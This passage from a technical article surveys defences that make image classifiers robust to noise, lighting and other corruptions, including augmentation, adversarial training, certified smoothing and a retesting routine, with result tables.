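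A model can also be trained with the filter in place. In 2019, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a low-pass filter in front of it. Its average accuracy over 15 everyday corruptions was 83.0%, compared with 77.3% for an ordinary network. But accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on lower contrast, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss that the filter made the model worse at handling smooth changes.

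### Training on noise

Adversarial training is the usual defence against pixel-wise noise, but it can make a model less robust to smooth changes. Yin and colleagues quote a result from Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast change in a CIFAR-10 benchmark. In their own experiments, Yin and colleagues found a smaller drop on lower contrast, from 82.3% to 77.0%, averaged over five levels of severity.

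The two results almost certainly come from different networks. If they came from the same pair, the adversarially trained network would have to beat the ordinary one by an average of about one point at the other four levels, despite being nine points worse on unaltered pictures. Both results show a loss, but its size is uncertain.

Training on smooth noise looks like the obvious remedy. Yin and colleagues tried it with fog. They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changed each Fourier wave, then trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each frequency. On the heat map, the network did become more robust to low-frequency waves. On fog itself it did worse at every level of severity:

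| Severity of fog | Ordinary training | Training on fog-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.06% | 90.90% |
| 2 | 94.84% | 87.26% |
| 3 | 93.95% | 81.20% |
| 4 | 90.72% | 71.75% |
| 5 | 74.29% | 46.26% |

Matching the spectrum isn't enough, because a spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up or how the change depends on the picture. Fog adds haze to the scene and also reduces its contrast, whereas the noise doesn't depend on the picture. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that natural pictures have most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but ignoring long waves means ignoring much of the object.

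### Training on more varied pictures

Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed its brightness and contrast steps, because the benchmark tests both. They also ran a stricter experiment, training on all the available corruptions except one and testing on that one, so each corruption in the last column below has its own network.

| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
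|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Lower contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% | 90.6% |

The left-out experiment is a good model for a retest, but a held-out pattern is a real test only if the training set contains nothing much like it. Performance on shot noise improved by 26 points, but the training set still contained other kinds of noise, including the very similar speckle noise. The benchmark contains nothing that similar to fog, and performance on fog improved by less than a point.

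### Training on single waves

Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, the method in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, needs no search. For each training picture it does the following:

1. Draw a frequency and a direction at random for each colour channel, and make a plane wave with an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. Draw a strength from an exponential distribution, so that weak waves are common and strong ones rare.
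3. Add the waves to the picture and clip it to the valid range.
4. Compute the classification loss on this picture and on a normally augmented copy, and train on the average of the two losses.

The striped pictures look so unlike normal ones that they would distort the network's batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance. The method therefore uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of picture. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 88.2% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 83.3% for training on the striped pictures without the separate layers and second loss.

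Training takes about twice the computation of the standard procedure. AugMax, which searches for difficult combinations of transformations, takes about eight times as much. The table shows the effect of adding the waves to two kinds of training. PRIME is an existing mixture of random image transformations.

| Network and training | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
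|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 94.2% | 94.7% | 73.7% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PRIME | 94.4% | 94.5% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 75.6% | 76.5% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, PRIME | 72.1% | 74.5% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

The waves reduce clean accuracy little or not at all, but on CIFAR-10 they add less than a point when the training is already varied. These benchmarks also use fixed corruptions, so they don't measure how well the model would resist a perturbation found by searching for the worst one.

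The method is also less suited to lighting changes than its name suggests. It draws frequencies evenly from 1 up to the picture's width in pixels. If these are cycles across the picture, fewer than 1% of the waves on a 224-pixel picture have three cycles or fewer, and none is as broad as a gradual change in brightness from one side to the other. This fits the paper's heat maps, which show the clearest improvement at middle and high frequencies. A tester worried about lighting could draw half of the frequencies from the lowest few cycles, but the fog experiment suggests that this might make real lighting changes harder to handle.

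### Searching over coefficients during training

A more direct approach is to train on the worst member of the family that the tester cares about. This is ordinary adversarial training with coefficients in place of pixels. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) does this for scanner images, using a smooth field Φ(c) that depends on a grid of control points c. For a classifier, the same idea is to choose the network's weights w to minimise

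$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\Phi(c)-1\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_w\big(x\odot\Phi(c),y\big)\Big],$$

where ⊙ multiplies the picture by the field pixel by pixel. With ε = 0.3, the field can darken or brighten any part of the picture by up to 30%.

This kind of training covers lighting changes far outside a pixel budget of 8/255, but it includes no fine noise. In the orange experiment by Liu and colleagues, adversarial lighting helped much more than random lighting, which suggests that searching for adversarial lighting is worth the extra computation. The blur training by Müller and colleagues gave no protection against a pixel-wise attack, so a model exposed to both threats needs training on both.

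### Training against noise and colour shifts together

Joint adversarial training uses several kinds of perturbation at once, but gains against one often come at the expense of another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a classifier has to respond to some useful direction u, so that its gradient g satisfies g·u ≥ C. The shortest gradient that does this has ℓ2 length C/‖u‖. If small colour shifts must also have no effect, g can't have any component in the subspace V of colour changes, and its length must be at least

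$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)}.$$

A longer gradient means that a smaller pixel-wise perturbation is enough to cause an error.

The size of the conflict depends on how much of u lies in V. If a fraction s of u's squared length lies in V, the gradient becomes longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). For s = 0.5 the increase is 41%, but for s = 0.01 it is only 0.5%. The theorem proves that a conflict exists whenever u lies partly in V, but not that it is large.

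Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD) processes images differently depending on the kind of perturbation. During training, it measures the spectrum and colour balance of images from each attack and sorts the attacks into six groups. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the image. At several points, the main network uses this prediction to select a mask over frequencies and a set of convolution filters trained for that group. Each mask is a smooth function built from ten Zernike polynomials.

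Xie and colleagues trained on two norm-bounded attacks and five colour attacks. These are results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, where ACE is one of the colour attacks:

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | ℓ2 noise, 0.5 | ACE | Average of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
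| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP, which was designed for several norms, did best against pixel-wise noise but almost completely failed against ACE. TaFD was more balanced, although an attacker who can choose among all seven attacks would leave it with at most 13.6% accuracy. It had the highest average in five of six combinations of dataset and network. On Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-34 it reached 12.2%, behind MNG at 14.1% and the simple average loss at 13.5%. (The text of the paper puts it second, but its own table puts it third.)

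The frequency masks explain only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, a single path gave an average of 26.0%, separate paths without frequency masks gave 29.4%, and the full method gave 31.9%.

An attacker might try to send a picture down the wrong path. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attack that rewards fooling the group classifier. For some attacks, the added term drove that classifier's accuracy close to zero, yet the main network made no more errors than before. This is encouraging, but the combined attack may be weaker because the added term diverts the search from causing errors in the main network. A stronger test would fix each of the six paths in turn, search for an error on that path, and keep only pictures that the classifier sends there.

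The larger gap is that every attack in the tests was also in the training set. Xie and colleagues also tried a spatial distortion and changes made through a generative model, but they trained on those too. With six groups for seven attacks, nearly every known attack can have its own path. An unfamiliar lighting pattern has no such path, and the results don't show how the network would handle it.

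### Guarantees over a few parameters

All the results so far depend on how well someone searched. A certificate is a guarantee that the label stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. The method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has a probability of at least p, the label can't change within a radius of

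$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 100 copies that all agree, p is at least 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, so r is about 1.5σ.

The perturbations this radius covers depend on how the noise is applied. For σ = 0.1, r = 0.15. If independent noise is added to all 150,528 pixel values, r is an ℓ2 distance, and a uniform brightness shift of that length changes each value by 0.15/388, or about 0.1/255. If the noise shifts the brightness of the whole image, r is a brightness shift of 0.15, or 38/255. The second guarantee covers a shift 388 times as large and is easier to obtain, because the model has to be accurate under random brightness shifts rather than heavy pixel noise.

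Brightness shifts are easier to handle because two in a row equal one larger shift, apart from clipping, so the random shift adds to any shift the picture already has. Rotation is harder because software has to interpolate between pixels, and two turns of five degrees don't give exactly the same picture as one turn of ten. *TSS* (2020) checks closely spaced angles and adds enough pixel noise to cover the interpolation error between them. To certify rotation together with brightness, it uses a random brightness shift as well as pixel noise.

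*GSmooth* (2022) extended such guarantees to several kinds of blur and to pixelation. On CIFAR-10, it certified the correct label for 82.5% of pictures under contrast changes with a parameter of up to 0.4, close to the 82.4% for *TSS*. Certified accuracy was 65.6% for rotation and 39.7% for rotational blur, though each transformation has its own parameter range. *DeformRS* (2021) covers rotation, scaling and other affine changes, as well as smooth warps described by low-frequency cosine coefficients. These warps move pixels instead of changing their brightness.

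When a perturbation has few enough parameters, a tester can sometimes use verification software instead of random sampling. A polynomial brightness field is linear in its coefficients, so an extra layer at the front of the network can turn the coefficients into a perturbed version of a given picture. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) does this for bias fields on CIFAR-10. The software then has to check a 16-dimensional box of coefficients instead of a 3,072-dimensional box of pixel values. The network being tested has eight convolutional layers, and the software has five minutes per case.

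### Guarantees over variation learned from data

Brightness and rotation are easy to write down, but many natural changes aren't. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, estimate them from data. For each picture, their method finds the 500 most similar pictures in a reference set and computes the principal directions in which these vary. It then adds noise along those directions, with more noise where the neighbours differ more. The guarantee covers an ellipsoid that extends

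$$r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$$

along direction j, where λⱼ is the neighbours' variance in that direction.

Niazi and colleagues tested the method on 100 face photographs from a dataset called CelebA, using a ResNet-18 that detects smiles. At σ = 1, certified accuracy was 86%, against 45% for ordinary smoothing. But the same σ gives very different amounts of noise in the two methods, so they also ran fairer comparisons:

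| Noise | Typical ℓ2 length | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, σ = 1 | 388 | 45% |
| All pixels, reduced to the same length | 60 | 47% |
| Equal noise along the learned directions | 60 | 82% |
| Noise scaled to the neighbours' variance | 60 | 86% |

Most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the learned directions. The last four points correspond to four photographs. Ordinary smoothing usually uses a model trained with noise, and this one wasn't, so the comparison understates how well ordinary smoothing can work.

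The guarantee can cover large perturbations. With 100 samples, r can reach about 1.5 at σ = 1, and the ellipsoid then extends a root-mean-square distance of about 4 along its axes. Ordinary smoothing had a similar certified accuracy, 87%, at σ = 0.05, where its radius is at most 0.075. But 500 neighbours define at most 499 directions out of 150,528. Random pixel-wise noise has only about 0.3% of its squared length in those directions, and the guarantee doesn't cover any perturbation that lies even partly outside them.

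The guarantee assumes that the method keeps using the neighbours of the original picture. A deployed system that receives only the altered picture would look up new neighbours and could return a different label. The learned directions can also include changes that ought to alter the label. In the CelebA examples, the classifier is meant to detect smiles, but the noise changes smiles and opens or closes mouths, so guaranteeing the same label is a fault when the noise removes a smile.

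Every parametric guarantee covers only the changes its parameters describe, so a model certified for brightness may still fail when a slight blur or a little sensor noise accompanies the brightness change. A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong from the start. Pixel-wise and parametric guarantees complement each other because pixel-wise guarantees cover every pattern of tiny pixel changes, while parametric guarantees cover much larger changes of a few kinds.

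### A retest routine

A retest has to find out whether the defence fixed the weakness or only the examples of it that the tester already had.

1. **Choose the held-out patterns before training.** Divide the pattern families into three groups: one for training, one for tuning and one for the final test. Hold out whole families, not just new random draws. If the training uses low-frequency cosine waves, a quadratic brightness field is too similar to count as held out. Fog, vignetting, lens blur or a multiplicative lighting change would be better choices. Set aside new photographs too.

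2. **Replay the old failures.** This takes one query per picture and shows whether the defence works at all. It can't show more than that, because the old perturbations were made for the old model.

3. **Search again from scratch.** Attack the whole system, including any filter or group classifier, with the same budgets and numbers of queries as before. For a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient, run the real step forwards and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Run a query-only search as well. If it finds failures that the gradient search misses, the defence is probably hiding its gradients.

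4. **Report each kind of perturbation separately.** Include unaltered pictures, pixel-wise noise under both norms, and smooth patterns from several frequency ranges. Then count the pictures that survive everything. If 60% survive pixel-wise noise and 60% survive lighting changes, anywhere from 20% to 60% may survive both.

5. **Recheck any certificate on the finished system.** Use the filter, image format and number of random copies that the system will have in use, and state the range of each parameter. Then add a small amount of pixel-wise noise to pictures inside that range, to see how quickly the model fails once it leaves the guaranteed set.

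6. **Run the held-out families once.** Compare the old and new models picture by picture, with the same confidence interval as for two pattern families. Decide in advance what loss is acceptable, for example no more than two points on any family. If the defence fails and the tester changes it in response, the held-out families have become tuning data, and the next retest needs new ones.
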